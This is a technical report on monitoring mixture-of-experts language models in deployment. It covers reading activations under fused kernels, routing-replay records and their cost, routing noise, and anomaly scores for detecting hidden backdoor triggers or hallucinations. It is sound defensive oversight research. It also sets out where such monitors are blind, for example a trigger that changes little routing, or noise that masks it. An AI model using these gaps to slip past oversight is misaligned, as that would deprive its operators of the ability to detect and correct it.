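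*DeepSeek-V4* cites earlier systems as inspiration for this design, including *FlashDMoE* (Aimuyo, Oh and Singh, 2025). The FlashDMoE kernel also keeps expert computation and communication on the GPU, so the CPU no longer has to launch each step. Neither a Python hook nor a recorded copy of the kind DMI-Lib uses can run inside such a kernel. Both can read only what exists before the kernel starts or after it ends, including the router input and the combined output.

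The fate of the values in between depends on the implementation:

- Moore Threads' *Mega MoE*, documentation from a Chinese GPU maker, describes a shared workspace that holds the experts' 8-bit inputs, routing data and intermediate activations. An extra kernel could copy the workspace before the next layer reuses it.
- AMD's *MegaMoE* describes a version for training that uses two kernels and applies the activation function between them. A tap could read the experts' intermediate values there.
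- Ożóg, Schreiber and Blübaum (2025), in *Alpha-MoE*, describe a kernel for tensor parallelism that runs from the first matrix multiplication to the last without a break. Reading the values in between would require changing the kernel, and each GPU would have only a slice of each expert.

DeepSeek's traffic figures suggest that each expert's output reaches the owner's memory separately. For each token and selected expert, the GPUs exchange $3h$ bytes, where $h$ is the model's width. The 8-bit copy sent to the expert takes $h$ bytes, and the 16-bit output takes $2h$. If the outputs do travel separately, a modified kernel could save them on arrival.

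Exporting them over the same links would make the traffic harder to hide. The two matrix multiplications take $6hd$ operations, where $d$ is the number of intermediate values in an expert. If a GPU performs $C$ operations per second and its links carry $B$ bytes per second, computation can cover all the communication when

$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d$$

For V4-Flash the limit is 4,096 operations per byte. Sending a second copy of each output to a scoring machine adds another $2h$ bytes and lowers the limit to $1.2d$, or about 2,460. The GPU would then need two thirds more bandwidth to keep its communication hidden behind computation.

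An operator could return to separate kernels, but DeepSeek reports that MegaMoE runs ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions. Giving up the fused kernel would reduce throughput by 33% to 42% if those figures apply to the whole server, and by less if they describe only the MoE layers. Either loss could easily exceed the overhead of copying a few hidden states.

Using separate kernels also requires more bookkeeping. vLLM lays out the activations either with one row per token or in a block for each expert, with room for a fixed number of tokens. If a GPU holds eight experts with room for 128 tokens each, the second layout has 1,024 rows even when only 300 contain data. The tap has to skip the empty rows and match the rest to their requests.

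vLLM may apply the router's weights inside the expert step or later, when it combines the outputs, depending on the communication software. The same tap could therefore read $E_i(u)$ on one server and $g_i E_i(u)$ on another. With a router weight of 0.2, the two differ by a factor of five, so a change of software could make ordinary traffic look anomalous.

### Four residual streams

According to DeepSeek's report, V4-Flash has four parallel residual streams, like V4-Pro. Its full state after a layer is 16,384 numbers (4 × 4,096), or 33 KB, more than twice the size of Kimi K2's. Reading it after all 43 layers produces 1.41 MB per token. V4-Flash uses only 13 billion parameters per token, so it produces about 108 bytes of hidden states per million parameters used, compared with 27 for Kimi K2. A busy server running V4-Flash would therefore fill its link to the host much sooner than one running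 Kimi K2.

Storing these states for a whole conversation would be even harder to justify. V4-Flash compresses its attention data so heavily that its KV cache grows by only 3 to 4 KB per token, according to a rough estimate from the model's dimensions. Storing all four streams from a single tap would take about ten times as much memory per token. vLLM's method of keeping hidden states in the KV cache therefore suits this model poorly.

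Reading only the block's merged input would cut the data to 8 KB. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, provide evidence on how much this might lose. They ran V4-Flash on 512 passages of web text and recorded how strongly each attention and feed-forward block reads from and writes to each stream. If $p_j$ is stream $j$'s share of the weight, the effective number of streams is

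$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

For instance, shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% count as 1.9 effective streams. On average, V4-Flash's blocks read from 2.0 effective streams and wrote to 1.8.

The model reads from different streams at different depths. Streams 0 and 1 dominate reading at 32 of the 44 blocks in layers 0 to 21, while streams 2 and 3 dominate at 36 of the 42 blocks after that. The streams also hold different information, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 after the first layer. A monitor that always read stream 0 would miss much of what the later layers use. In an earlier study of much smaller models with a related design, one stream dominated throughout, so small models aren't a reliable guide to which stream to read.

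The block's input reflects the model's own weighting of the streams, but a monitor that reads only this input can miss information in a stream that the block hardly uses. Such information may stay in that stream for several layers, because the later layers hardly mix the streams. When Zhao and colleagues turned off the mixing in layers 22 to 42, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% when they turned it off in the earlier layers. Reading the block's input at several depths would give a monitor more chances to detect the information when a later block uses it.

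The less-used streams still contribute to the model's predictions. Limiting every block to its three strongest streams for each token raised perplexity by at most 2.7%, but limiting every block to two raised it by 12% to 14%. These tests used ordinary text and standard benchmarks. A backdoor might rely on a stream that the model barely uses on ordinary text, so a team should compare the block's input with all four streams on models that contain planted triggers.

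*HyperDFlash* (2026) offers indirect evidence for reading all four streams. Its draft model for DeepSeek-V4 takes the streams before V4 merges them, and the paper reports longer accepted proposals than with V4's built-in draft module or the standard version of the same design. But the training method also changed, so the extra streams may not account for all of the improvement.

The router input looks like the best compromise for a first attempt. In V4-Flash, it is the feed-forward block's merged input after normalisation. It takes 8 KB, is held on the request's owner and is available before the fused expert kernel starts. Normalisation removes the vector's overall magnitude, so a team that wants to detect unusually large hidden states would have to record the magnitude as one extra number.

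### interp-engine's speed

Lin reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on large models such as V4-Flash. In a demonstration with the Jacobian Lens, one of Neuronpedia's analysis tools, it produced the same output as Transformers about seven times faster. These gains matter to researchers who would otherwise use Transformers, but an operator needs to know how much slower the server is than vLLM with no taps, which the announcement does not report.

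A tool can be much faster than Transformers whether its overhead relative to plain vLLM is small or large. *vLLM-lens* was much faster than Transformers but about 20% slower than plain vLLM. For interp-engine, a 40-fold speedup over Transformers would mean a 20% loss of throughput if plain vLLM ran V4-Flash 50 times as fast as Transformers, and a 50% loss if plain vLLM ran it 80 times as fast.

The fastest mode of interp-engine uses more memory, which also affects the result. The developers provide a calculator that estimates how many requests a given GPU can handle at once for a given model and set of taps. An operator should still measure throughput with the taps off and on, using the same fused kernels and the same division of the model across GPUs as in live service.

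The developers checked interp-engine's output for more than 50 models against Transformers and other tools, and found errors in some of those tools. V4 allows a stricter check, because DeepSeek's own kernels give bit-for-bit identical results for a token wherever it appears in a batch. On a server that uses these kernels throughout, the test with known prompts, run alone and in mixed batches, should give exact matches, not just matches within rounding error.

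### Whether individual experts are worth reading

Reading the experts might justify the extra data and kernel changes if experts represented concepts much more clearly than other parts of a model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested this on 12 dense and MoE models, using 58 concepts drawn from grammar, LaTeX, programming code and ordinary text. Each concept had a dataset of 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept.

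They then trained probes on the intermediate values, or neurons, of every feed-forward block and every expert. Each expert's probes used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Each probe used $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64, chosen because their average activations differed most with and without the concept. The researchers tested each probe on a quarter of the data and reported the best layer for each concept and, for MoE models, the best expert in that layer.

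Probes that read a single neuron in an expert often performed almost as well as probes that read many, while single-neuron probes on dense models did much worse. Probes did better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, than on OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Results were also better in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of them, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. V4-Flash uses 2.3%, so its experts might be even easier to read, but the study did not include a model of that size.

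These results provide little evidence about whether a monitor would detect more by reading experts. The experts' advantage was largest when probes used one neuron and shrank as they used more. A probe on the residual stream can combine thousands of values with almost no extra compute, so it can work even when no single neuron represents the concept. Herbst and colleagues compared experts with dense feed-forward blocks, but an operator would need a comparison with the residual stream of the same MoE model.

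Their method may also favour MoE models, because the best of many candidates tends to score higher than the best of a few. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward blocks. In live use, a probe on one expert can score only the tokens that reach that expert, or one in 43 for an average expert in V4-Flash. Complete coverage would require probes on about 11,000 experts.

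Individual experts seem more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe the role of every expert in selected layers of three MoE models. One expert, for example, closed LaTeX brackets. For most experts, another language model could use the description to recognise text that activated the expert, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.8.

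An operator could prepare similar descriptions for its own model and rerun flagged requests on a separate server with unfused kernels. Since the router may select an expert that then contributes very little, Herbst and colleagues measured the size of each contribution as

$$g_i \, \lVert E_i(u) \rVert$$

Recording this for every selected expert in V4-Flash takes 258 numbers per token, or about half a kilobyte. An analyst could then see which experts contributed more than usual to a flagged answer and look up what those experts normally do, without slowing the live server.

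## Routing replay and the cost of recording expert choices

Reading activations inside an expert may require changes to a fused kernel, but a team can get the router's choices from software it probably already runs. vLLM and SGLang return these choices with each response if the operator turns the option on. Their developers added the option for reinforcement learning, where the training software needs a record of which experts the inference server used.

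### Two engines with the same weights

Reinforcement learning for language models alternates between generating answers, which a program scores, and training the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually, an inference engine such as SGLang generates the answers, and a separate training engine such as Nvidia's Megatron processes the same tokens again to compute the update. Both engines use the same weights but round intermediate values differently, so their routers sometimes select different experts for the same token. The token's probability in training then differs from its probability during generation, which makes the update less accurate.

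Ma, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) that this mismatch can ruin a training run. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with 30 billion parameters. After 60 steps of one run, the training and inference engines gave probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens, and the run collapsed.

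In rollout routing replay (R3), the inference engine generates a rollout, which is an answer used for training, and records which experts it selects for each token and MoE layer. The training engine then uses these experts instead of selecting its own. It still computes their weights from its own router scores, so training can still adjust the router.

With replay, fewer than 0.01% of tokens had such a large difference in probability, and no run collapsed. Without replay, the run with frozen router weights also collapsed, at about step 120.

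An earlier kind of replay recorded the choices inside the training engine, so it needed nothing from the inference server but could not remove the mismatch between the two engines. *Predictive Routing Replay for MoE-based LLM Reinforcement Learning* identifies another weakness in this method: the recorded choices go out of date as training changes the router. A live monitor doesn't have this problem as long as the operator keeps serving the same weights.

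### What vLLM and SGLang return

vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes two arrays of 16-bit expert numbers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. Each array has three dimensions: the token, the MoE layer and the expert's rank among those selected. For Kimi K2, a prompt of 2,000 tokens would produce an array of 2,000 × 60 × 8 numbers.

The capture works much like DMI-Lib's. Each MoE layer writes its expert choices into a GPU buffer as part of the CUDA graph, and the server copies them to the host in the background. For fused kernels that select the experts internally, vLLM relies on FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, to write out the choices from inside the kernel.

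Several restrictions in this documentation affect a monitor:

- The record arrives only when the request finishes, too late to stop an answer midway.
- vLLM rejects the option on servers that use pipeline parallelism, sequence parallelism or asynchronous scheduling, in which the CPU prepares the next step before the current one ends.
- If the server interrupts a request and resumes it later, it drops the record so far and returns an empty value with no other warning.
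- Prompt tokens from the prefix cache have −1 in place of expert numbers.

vLLM's stable source code appears to be newer and removes some of these limits. It accepts sequence parallelism, at the price of an extra exchange between GPUs in every MoE layer. It also keeps the records of cached tokens and can retrieve those of an interrupted request.

SGLang records expert choices only if a server setting is on and the request includes a flag, so an operator can choose to record just part of the traffic. It returns four-byte expert numbers as base64 text, which comes to about 2.6 KB per token for Kimi K2. By default, each new turn of a conversation repeats the record of all earlier turns. These repeated transfers cause bottlenecks in training, so SGLang lets the client skip the tokens it already has.

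NVIDIA's *Router Replay*, a page about its NeMo RL training software, notes that vLLM occasionally returns fewer routing entries than expected. NeMo RL marks the missing entries, lets Megatron's own router choose the experts for them, and logs how often this happens. A monitor can't fill the gaps this way, so it should also log the share of missing entries and treat the affected tokens as unscored.

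### The size of a routing record

The size of a record follows from the model's published dimensions:

$$\text{bytes per token} = \text{MoE layers} \times \text{experts per token} \times \text{bytes per expert number}$$

The expert choices for one token in Kimi K2 take up 960 bytes (60 mixture-of-experts layers × 8 experts × 2 bytes per expert index). The token's hidden state at a single layer is about 15 times as large, and its hidden states from all 61 layers are about 900 times as large.

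| Model | MoE layers | Experts per token | Record per token | Compared with KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 8 | 768 bytes | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 | 8 | 928 bytes | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 60 | 8 | 960 bytes | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 6 | 516 bytes | about 15% |

V4-Flash has the smallest record, but its percentage is high because its KV cache is also very small. Kimi K3 selects 16 experts per layer, so its record could take up to 2,976 bytes if all 93 layers have experts.

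Each expert number fits in one byte for a model with 256 experts, and vLLM's newer code uses one byte where it can when it stores the records on the host. Kimi K2 has 384 experts, so each number needs nine bits, and a custom format could reduce the record to 540 bytes.

At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second, a node serving Kimi K2 would produce about 13 MB of routing records per second, or 1.2 TB per day. An operator could keep a week of records, about 8 TB per node, and rescore old traffic after improving its anomaly score. Keeping a week of hidden states from one layer would take about 120 TB per node.

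Stored records of expert choices may reveal what users wrote. In DeepSeek-V4's first three MoE layers, the choice of experts depends only on the token's identity, so anyone with the model's weights could probably recover much of the text from the record.

### How much recording slows the server

Ma and colleagues timed ten steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B-A3B with routing replay and ten without. Each run processed about 200 million tokens. Replay raised the time per token by 3.45%, reducing throughput from 42,321 to 40,910 tokens per second.

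This timing covered the whole training step, including generation, the training passes, the weight update and the transfers between the engines, so it doesn't show how much recording alone slows the inference server. If generation took half of each step and caused all of the delay, the server would have slowed by about 7%. If the delay came from replaying the choices in training, the server might hardly have slowed at all. Swift's *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, a guide to another training library, puts the generation delay at under 3%, but the ten-step test did not time generation separately.

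How the software moves the records can greatly affect how much replay slows training. *Relax* (2026), which presents a training system of the same name, reports that replay lengthened each step of training Qwen3-30B-A3B by 32% on veRL, an open-source training framework, but by only 1.9% on Relax. Relax transfers the records in the background, so the rest of the step doesn't wait for them. The Relax team had an interest in making its own system look good, however. Versions or settings must matter too, because Ma and colleagues also built their system on veRL and had a far smaller slowdown than 32%.

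vLLM's figure is the most useful for an operator because it describes a server without any training. With random prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of the same length, recording reduced throughput by about 2%. The GPU buffer took about 14 MB for a model with 40 MoE layers and 22 experts per token. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, did not change. vLLM does not name the hardware, and it does not specify whether the baseline server used asynchronous scheduling. If it did not, an operator who has to turn that feature off could lose more than 2%.

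According to vLLM, most of the overhead comes from the small copy in each MoE layer, which takes time no matter how few bytes it moves. For comparison, DMI-Lib copied the hidden states from every layer of small dense models with about 6% overhead under moderate load. Recording expert choices instead of hidden states therefore saves a lot of memory and bandwidth, but perhaps improves speed by only a few percentage points.

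### Records for cached prompts

When a server takes part of a prompt from the prefix cache, the routers make no new choices for those tokens, so there is nothing new to record. Ma and colleagues therefore store the earlier routing record alongside the KV cache. This especially helps agents that call tools over many turns, because each turn reuses the conversation so far. Without a stored record, the server would have to process that text again to find out which experts it had used.

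The record can stay in host memory, so it takes no GPU space from the KV cache. In the Qwen3-30B-A3B setup, each of the eight GPUs has 40 GB of cache, and the matching records take about 2.5 GB of host memory for the whole machine.

Ma and colleagues found that a router's output can vary for the same prefix, although Swift's guide justifies the caching by stating that it is deterministic. Caching is still the right method because the answer depends on the cached attention data, which the experts selected in the original pass helped produce. The stored record lists exactly those experts, while a new pass over the same text might select slightly different ones.

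vLLM's newer code gives each token position in the KV cache a matching place in a table on the host. The table covers the whole cache and can reach several gigabytes, though it would need only about 0.7 GB for the Kimi K2 Thinking server with room for 715,072 tokens. An operator who also reloads KV caches from disk should test this carefully. The reloaded tokens skip the forward pass, so their places in the table might still contain records from whatever text was there before.

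### How often routers disagree

To measure the mismatch between engines, Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang and then ran the same tokens through Megatron. Averaged across layers, the routers selected a different set of experts for about 10% of tokens. About 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one of the 48 layers. On average, about six of a token's 384 expert choices (1.6%) changed. Routers also made different selections when the same software processed the same text twice under identical conditions.

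The cause is rounding. The next number that bfloat16 can represent after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, which brings the total to 258. GPU kernels add thousands of products in an order that can depend on the software and the batch size. They usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the errors smaller than in this example but does not eliminate them.

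A small error usually has a small effect in a dense model, but in an MoE model it can swap the experts ranked eighth and ninth if their scores are almost equal. Up to an eighth of the routed output then comes from a different expert. This changes the hidden state, which makes further swaps more likely in later layers. In the measurements, the average number of changed choices per token rose from 0.02 in the first layer to 0.21 in the 37th, then fell in the last few.

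Replay gives good evidence that these swaps matter. In the reasoning version of the model, about 3.4 tokens in 10,000 had probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two between the engines. Forcing the training engine to use the recorded experts reduced this to 0.13 in 10,000, within the range of the dense Qwen3 models tested.

### Noise in a routing-based anomaly score

This disagreement sets a noise floor for any anomaly score based on routing. If a trigger changes two of a token's 384 choices while rounding changes about six, the score for that token can't reliably separate the trigger from the rounding. Averaging over a long answer reduces random noise but doesn't remove a consistent difference between two engines, so a team that collects baseline records on one engine and monitors another could get false alarms on harmless traffic. Updating the server's kernels might have the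 same effect.

The noise also depends on the text. Among common tokens, the digit 0 had the most changed choices, with an average of 17. The other digits averaged between 14 and 16, and a line break averaged about seven. Ma and colleagues suggest that hidden states change more sharply during calculations, which makes the selection less stable. A monitor that flags unstable routing would therefore tend to flag mathematics.

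The level of noise in Kimi K2 is unknown. The most similar model tested is Moonlight-16B-A3B, a smaller MoE model. Like Kimi K2, it comes from Moonshot AI and uses a sigmoid in its router. Its share of tokens with large probability differences was about a fifteenth of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. This suggests that some MoE models are much more stable than others, but this share measures differences in probabilities, not in expert choices.

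An operator can measure the noise on its own server by sending the same prompts several times, alone and among other traffic, and counting how many expert choices change. vLLM's example code includes a script that compares expert IDs across repeated runs. Noise should be lower within one engine than between two engines, because the kernels are the same. On DeepSeek-V4, kernels that give identical results wherever a token appears in the batch should remove most of the noise within an engine.

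A monitor could also give less weight to close routing decisions. Saving every router score in Kimi K2 would take 46 KB per token, but saving only the gap between the eighth and ninth scores in each layer would add 120 bytes per token to the record. The vLLM and SGLang interfaces return only expert numbers, so the team would have to write its own code to save the gaps.

### Counters for load balancing

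Servers that use expert parallelism already collect a much smaller summary of routing, the number of tokens each expert receives, and use it to choose which experts get extra copies. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two methods that also balance the load as the server dispatches tokens. Waterfill distributes the shared expert's work, and LPLB divides tokens among the copies of the routed experts.

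If $S_{\ell,t}$ is the set of experts selected for token $t$ in layer $\ell$, the counter for expert $e$ is

$$n_{\ell,e} = \sum_t \mathbf{1}[e \in S_{\ell,t}]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the router selected the expert and 0 otherwise. Kimi K2 needs 23,040 counters, one for each routed expert in each MoE layer. At four bytes each, they take up 92 KB whether they cover a second or a day. Ten minutes of per-token records at 14,000 tokens per second would take up 8 GB. Since the server maintains the counters anyway, a monitor could read them at almost no extra cost.

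But the counters combine tokens from all users. Suppose a hidden trigger sends all 2,100 tokens of one request to the same expert in some layer, which would be an extreme change. In ten minutes the server processes 8.4 million tokens, and an average expert in that layer receives about 175,000 of them. The triggered request raises that total by about 1.2%, and an ordinary change in users' topics could easily move it further. Even if the monitor detected the rise, the server would have processed about 4,000 requests of that length in those ten minutes, and nobody could tell from the counters which one was responsible.

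Shorter periods would narrow the search, but a busy server still mixes many requests in each forward pass. The counters are better suited to detecting broad shifts in traffic, which an operator could take as a sign that its sample of ordinary requests is out of date.

A useful compromise would be to keep a separate set of counters for each request. The server could add up the per-token record as the request runs and store only the totals. With two bytes per counter, this takes 46 KB for Kimi K2, compared with 2 MB for the full record of a 2,100-token request. The totals don't preserve the order of the tokens, so a short burst of unusual routing in a long answer might not be noticeable. The operator should check that the server counts all copies of an expert under one number. Otherwise, moving an expert to another GPU could look like a change in the model's behaviour.

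## Expert choices as a signal of unusual computation

Recording expert choices takes little memory and may slow a server by only about 2%. The record is useful to a monitor only if it changes when the model computes something unusual. That depends on how much of the computation expert choices can reflect.

### The information in a routing record

Kimi K2's router picks 8 of 384 experts, so each layer has about 11 quadrillion possible combinations. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, use such counts to limit the entropy of a choice, which is the average amount of information it carries. If layer $\ell$ selects a set $S_\ell$ of $k$ experts from $n$, then

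$$H(S_\ell) \le \log_2 \binom{n}{k}$$

In Kimi K2, the expert choices for one token contain at most about 53 bits of information per layer, or 400 bytes over all 60 MoE layers. A single hidden state in 16-bit precision takes 114,688 bits.

A router reaches this limit only if it uses every combination of experts equally often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which gives a limit of 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate from a large sample of web text that the layers' choices add up to 206 bits. The true total is lower because layers partly repeat each other, especially the first seven. But identifying one token in the model's vocabulary takes fewer than 18 bits, so the record of expert choices could also hold considerable information about context.

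The choice of experts at a layer depends only on the router's input $u$, so it can't contain any information about a trigger that $u$ lacks, and it probably contains much less than $u$ does. Each router score depends on a dot product $u \cdot e_i$, and adding a vector $v$ to $u$ changes none of the scores if $e_i \cdot v = 0$ for every expert. In Kimi K2, such vectors form a subspace of at least 6,784 of the 7,168 dimensions. A shift in a random direction has, on average, only 5.4% of its squared length in the other 384 dimensions, which can affect the scores. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that tokens with similar hidden states must activate similar experts, but tokens with different hidden states may also activate similar experts.

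Expert choices from all layers together can reflect more than those from a single layer. Kimi K2's 60 routers together have 23,040 expert vectors, more than three times the model's width, so a change that does not affect one router's choices may affect another's. Attention also brings in information from other tokens between layers, so the choices at layer 50 can reflect information that was not yet in the same token's hidden state at layer 20.

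Routing can even change without changing the model's output. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the example of two experts that return the same vector for the current input. If the router swaps one for the other and gives it the same weight, every token probability stays the same, so a monitor that reads only the output can't detect the swap.

In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) measured how much worse a probe performs when it reads expert choices instead of hidden states. They used 290 pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. In each pair, one solution was correct up to a given step and the other had its first error at that step. They trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of step. The table shows the AUROC of probes that read different parts of the same layer in two MoE models.

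| What the probe reads | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.865 | 0.881 |
| Router input | 0.872 | 0.885 |
| Router scores of all experts | 0.818 | 0.860 |
| Weights of the selected experts | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| Which experts the router selected | 0.701 | 0.670 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, so the list of chosen experts alone keeps about half of the residual stream's advantage over guessing. Most of the loss comes from discarding the scores. All 384 scores from one Kimi K2 layer take up less space than a full routing record and might be the better signal. But each of these probes read one layer and learned from labelled examples, so the results don't show how well a score computed from the whole record without labels would work.

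Du and colleagues also replaced router scores during a forward pass with scores recorded on another solution. Doing this in every MoE layer changed how nine models judged a step, but whether the replacement came from a correct or an erroneous step clearly mattered in only one. When they replaced the residual stream at a single layer, this mattered in eight of the nine. The experiment makes it plausible that some misbehaviour depends mainly on the residual stream and hardly changes the routing, although a monitor can use a signal even if it doesn't affect the model's judgement.

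### Turning expert choices into a score

Router entropy measures how evenly a router spreads its scores. If $p_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the total score in a layer, the entropy is

$$H_\ell = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

High entropy in the experts' scores means that no expert stands out, perhaps because the input is unfamiliar. Calculating entropy requires every expert's score, which the records from vLLM and SGLang leave out. The GPU could compute the entropy and export one number per layer.

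Frequency divergence compares the experts that a request uses with those that ordinary traffic uses. Let $f_e$ be the share of the request's selections that go to expert $e$, and $q_e$ the share in a reference sample:

$$D_\ell = \sum_e f_e \log_2 \frac{f_e}{q_e}$$

The result is zero when the shares match. A set of counters for each request is enough to compute it.

Combination rarity measures whether experts appear together that rarely do so. No sample could cover 11 quadrillion combinations, but each Kimi K2 layer has only 73,536 possible pairs of experts, and a token uses 28 of them. If $P$ is the set of pairs in a token's selection and $q_{ij}$ is the share of ordinary tokens that use both $i$ and $j$, the average rarity is

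$$R_\ell = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P} \log_2 q_{ij}$$

In this example, a layer has four experts, A to D, and selects two per token. In ordinary traffic, 45% of tokens use A and B, 45% use C and D, 5% use A and C, and 5% use B and D. Each expert therefore receives a quarter of all selections. The table gives scores for three requests of ten tokens each.

| Pairs used | Frequency divergence | Average rarity |
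|---|---|---|
| A and B five times, C and D five times | 0 | 1.15 bits |
| A and B nine times, C and D once | 0.53 bits | 1.15 bits |
| A and C five times, B and D five times | 0 | 4.32 bits |

Frequency divergence picks out only the request that overuses A and B. The request with unusual pairs uses all four experts equally, so only the rarity score picks it out. Router entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its scores across the experts, which neither of the other measures captures. Two tokens with score shares of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) both go to A and B, but their entropies are 1.72 and 2.00 bits.

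Short requests need their own baseline, because a single threshold would flag many of them simply for being short. With $n$ independent selections among $N$ experts, chance alone produces a divergence of about $(N-1)/(2n \ln 2)$ bits. For Kimi K2, this is 0.35 bits for a request of 100 tokens and 0.016 bits for one of 2,100.

### InnerExpert

The most detailed study of routing signals as a detector concerns hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) presents InnerExpert, which scores every token of an answer, and tests it on OLMoE-1B-7B, which selects 8 of 64 experts, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which selects 8 of 128.

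The training data came from news questions asked in 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question twice, once with supporting evidence and once without, and another language model marked the hallucinated parts. InnerExpert then trained an ordinary classifier on two signals available in any transformer, computed from hidden states and attention, and six that exist only in MoE models:

- router entropy
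- expert usage, the share of router weight that each expert has received since the answer began
- Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_i u_i^2$, where $u_i$ is expert $i$'s share of usage
- the inverse Herfindahl index, $1/\sum_i u_i^2$, which is the effective number of experts in use
- expert similarity, the average cosine similarity between the outputs of a token's selected experts
- the expert hidden score, which measures how varied each expert's outputs have been during the answer

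An operator can compute the first four from router scores and weights. The last two need the full output of every selected expert, which fused kernels often don't make available.

The test used 365 news questions from the first half of 2026 and 200 questions from each of four other datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over all five datasets. "Usage entropy" is the entropy of the expert usage shares. HaluNet is an earlier detector that uses hidden states and token probabilities but no routing data.

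| Signal or detector | OLMoE, whole answers | Gemma, whole answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 | 0.574 | 0.446 |
| Usage entropy | 0.613 | 0.884 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Gini impurity | 0.599 | 0.824 | 0.561 | 0.626 |
| Inverse Herfindahl index | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.675 | 0.602 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 | 0.442 | 0.437 |
| Expert hidden score | 0.693 | 0.722 | 0.640 | 0.466 |
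| Ordinary hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.722 | 0.605 | 0.551 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 | – | – |
| InnerExpert (XGBoost classifier) | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.753 |

Per-expert hidden states did not clearly beat pure routing signals. On OLMoE, the expert hidden score was only slightly better than the inverse Herfindahl index for whole answers, and on Gemma, three of the routing signals beat both per-expert signals. An operator could therefore skip per-expert hidden states, the most resource-intensive readings, and perhaps lose little. But no routing signal was reliable on both models, and on Gemma, router entropy tended to be lower in hallucinated answers, the opposite of what its definition suggests.

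Differences between rows warrant caution. Gini impurity equals one minus the reciprocal of the inverse Herfindahl index, so the two rank tokens identically within one layer. Their AUROCs still differ by almost 0.09 on OLMoE, which means how scores are combined across layers and tokens has a large effect. In three of the five datasets, OLMoE also gave only 19 to 22 correct answers out of 400, too few for precise results.

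Gemma's usage entropy of 0.884 might partly reflect the length of its answers. Usage accumulates over an answer, so longer answers tend to use more experts. In the published examples, Gemma often answered in two or three words when it had evidence and in full sentences when it had none. Hallucinations appeared in 13% of its training answers with evidence and 85% of those without. Comparing answers of equal length would show how much of the signal is independent of length.

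Fonseca and colleagues did not train their classifier without the six MoE signals, so nobody can tell how much accuracy those signals add. The closest available comparison is with HaluNet, which InnerExpert beat by 0.031 on OLMoE and 0.011 on Gemma. However, the two detectors also differ in design, and Fonseca and colleagues had to rebuild HaluNet from its description.

The missing comparison would have to be done carefully. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on image classifiers in which routing, by design, carried no extra information. Adding routing data still seemed to improve a small neural probe in 308 of 600 tests. The training software had kept the version of the probe with the best accuracy, but the researchers scored the probes on their probability estimates. When they chose versions by the quality of those estimates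 instead, the false gains disappeared, but the corrected test also missed weak signals they had planted. A linear probe showed no false gains.

InnerExpert's overhead of about 3% is in peak GPU memory, which rose from 12.66 to 13.08 GB on OLMoE and from 46.8 to 48.1 GB on Gemma. The detector slowed generation much more. Generating 100 tokens took roughly three times as long on OLMoE (3.5 seconds instead of 1.15) and two and a half times as long on Gemma (9.4 seconds instead of 3.8). Fonseca and colleagues timed the extraction of all six MoE signals together, so we can't tell how much time the routing signals alone would add. Much of the extra time probably went into saving every expert's output and analysing matrices that grow with the length of the answer. A monitor that only counts expert choices wouldn't need either step.

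### Unfamiliar, harmful and triggered inputs

Hallucination detectors learn from labelled examples. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) ran a test closer to anomaly detection, using router entropy without training on the inputs to be detected. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter IBM Granite MoE model on one set of science questions, then measured whether the entropy at the last token distinguished those questions from others.

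| Questions to detect | AUROC of router entropy |
|---|---|
| Easier science exam questions | 0.612 |
| Harder science exam questions | 0.633 |
| Medicine | 0.679 |
| Law | 0.683 |

The average is 0.652. If scores on both kinds of question follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of familiar questions would catch only about 4% of unfamiliar ones, and one that flags 10% would catch about 23%.

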